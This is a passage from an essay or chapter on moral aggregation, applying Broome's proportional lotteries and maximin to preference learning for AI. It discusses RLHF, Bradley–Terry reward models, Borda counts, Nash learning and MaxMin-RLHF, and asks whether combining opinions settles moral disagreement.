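However, we still need to know how to treat strong and weak claims fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, proposes that we respect claims in proportion to their strength and defends some use of randomness. Suppose we therefore draw one of the 20,006 people at random, with chances proportional to the strength of their claims, and answer that person's call. The dying person is then 10,000 times as likely to be drawn as any one person with a headache. But the headaches together have a 44 per cent chance of getting the team, compared with 33 per cent for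 the legs and 22 per cent for the death. A critic of aggregation will still object to this result, even though each claim has received its proportionate chance.

### Averages and minorities in preference learning

The dispute about aggregation also arises in methods for learning from people's preferences, as in early work on self-driving cars. The Moral Machine project asked the public about trolley problems involving such cars. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed fitting a simple model to each person's answers and averaging the models.

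Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this proposal for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They found that even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If people answer strategically, there may be no stable outcome in which each group sticks to one way of answering, but whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

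We can see where the shortfall comes from by picturing each group's preferences as an arrow, with one coordinate for each feature that matters. Suppose the arrows are equally long, the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population, and the cases are spread evenly in all directions. If the arrows are at right angles, the average arrow matches the minority's preference in about 26 per cent of disputes. If they are 150 degrees apart, the share drops to about 13 per cent.

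#### What a comparison leaves out

Another problem with RLHF is that a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and two possible responses have the following value for them.

| | Each of 80 users | Each of 20 users | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Response B | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 |

Response B has the higher average because 20 users prefer it strongly, while the other 80 prefer A only mildly. The standard model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, assumes that someone picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better A is for them. The 80 users then each pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and the 20 users almost never do. A wins about 59 per cent of all comparisons, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A the higher score.

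This fits what *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) warns about, that training on users with different preferences does not necessarily rank responses by their average value across users. To address this, the paper estimates that average from both what people choose and how long they take to choose.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, the scores instead rank responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which amounts to a Borda count. This isn't always bad for minorities. With many candidate responses, the Borda count tends to favour a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a response that most people like and the rest hate.

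They also report how much average value this can lose. Suppose η measures how reliably people pick the response that is better for them. When η is large and we train only for the highest score, the best achievable average can be at least about η times the average we get. A method called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores, but looks for a model whose responses hold up best in comparisons against any rival's. It lowers the worst-case ratio to about η/2, and no method can do better with one anonymous comparison per person. But Nash learning is best here only by a utilitarian standard, since the loss is measured by the average.

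A critic of aggregation would still object even if strength of preference were measured correctly. If the 80 users became 180, the average would be 5.5 for A and 5.1 for B. Enough mild preferences would then outweigh the strong ones, just as enough headaches outweigh a death when harms are simply added up.

#### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to training. Its method fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the example, this favours B, however many users prefer A, because B gives the worst-served group 5 instead of 1.

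The protection is as absolute as it is under maximin generally. If B were worth only 2 to each of the 80 users and 1.1 to each of the 20, the method would still favour it over A, because B's lowest value would be 1.1 and A's is 1.

Maximin also needs information that comparisons don't provide. In the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices depend only on the differences between rewards. If we added 5 to both rewards of the 20 users, making them 6 and 11, the model would predict the same comparisons. But the lowest reward would then be 6 for A and 5 for B, so maximin would favour A. The average would still favour B, because both averages would rise by the same amount. As d'Aspremont and Gevers pointed out about moral rules, maximin depends on who is worse off than whom. Someone has to supply that information before the training can protect the right group.

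A single comparison from each person may not reveal that a response divides people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about the worst off prefers the first. If people choose between the two, half pick each, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

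Later work tries to serve minorities better. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-served group is a minority, which is when protection matters most. Their method learns traits that the groups' judgments have in common instead of fitting each group separately. In its best result across several language tasks, it improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which its responses were preferred, by 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF.

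*PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. It keeps that model and trains a second version further on the minority's data. Someone must then decide how to use the two models when they disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that even successful training can leave several candidate answers, and that choosing among them takes an explicit rule. It adds that no training method can correct for feedback from unrepresentative people, which is Seth Baum's problem of standing again.

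### How much does the relocation argument prove?

These results support the claim that a moral choice remains after we decide to combine opinions. A developer who averages rewards and one who trains for the worst-served group can start from the same users and build different chatbots. But the relocation argument gives no reason to prefer either method.

The relocation argument also applies to designers who don't consult anyone. To program leximin into the rescue system, they must decide whose well-being counts and how to measure it. Seth Baum accepts this, and thinks that such decisions can matter more than whether designers use social choice at all. So the argument can't show that writing in a moral theory is better than combining opinions. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue for the stronger conclusion that when reasonable people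 disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions for AI give us neither good enough grounds to believe a controversial output nor the political legitimacy to impose it. That conclusion needs a standard of legitimacy, which the relocation argument doesn't supply.

Moving a choice can also make it easier, because people who will never agree about headaches may agree that listing a restaurant's floors separately shouldn't change where a group eats, or that a response everyone prefers should get the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report that reward models of a restricted form can fail even the second test, which we can call a defect without a theory of aggregation. Sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. With 64 per cent of first choices, limited aggregation would win under both instant runoff and ranked pairs, whatever the rest of the ballots looked like. But Voorhoeve's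 sample wasn't representative, so the result still depends on whom we ask.

When the methods disagree, as they do on the 23 ballots, we could hold another vote on which one to use, but someone would have to decide how to count that vote too.
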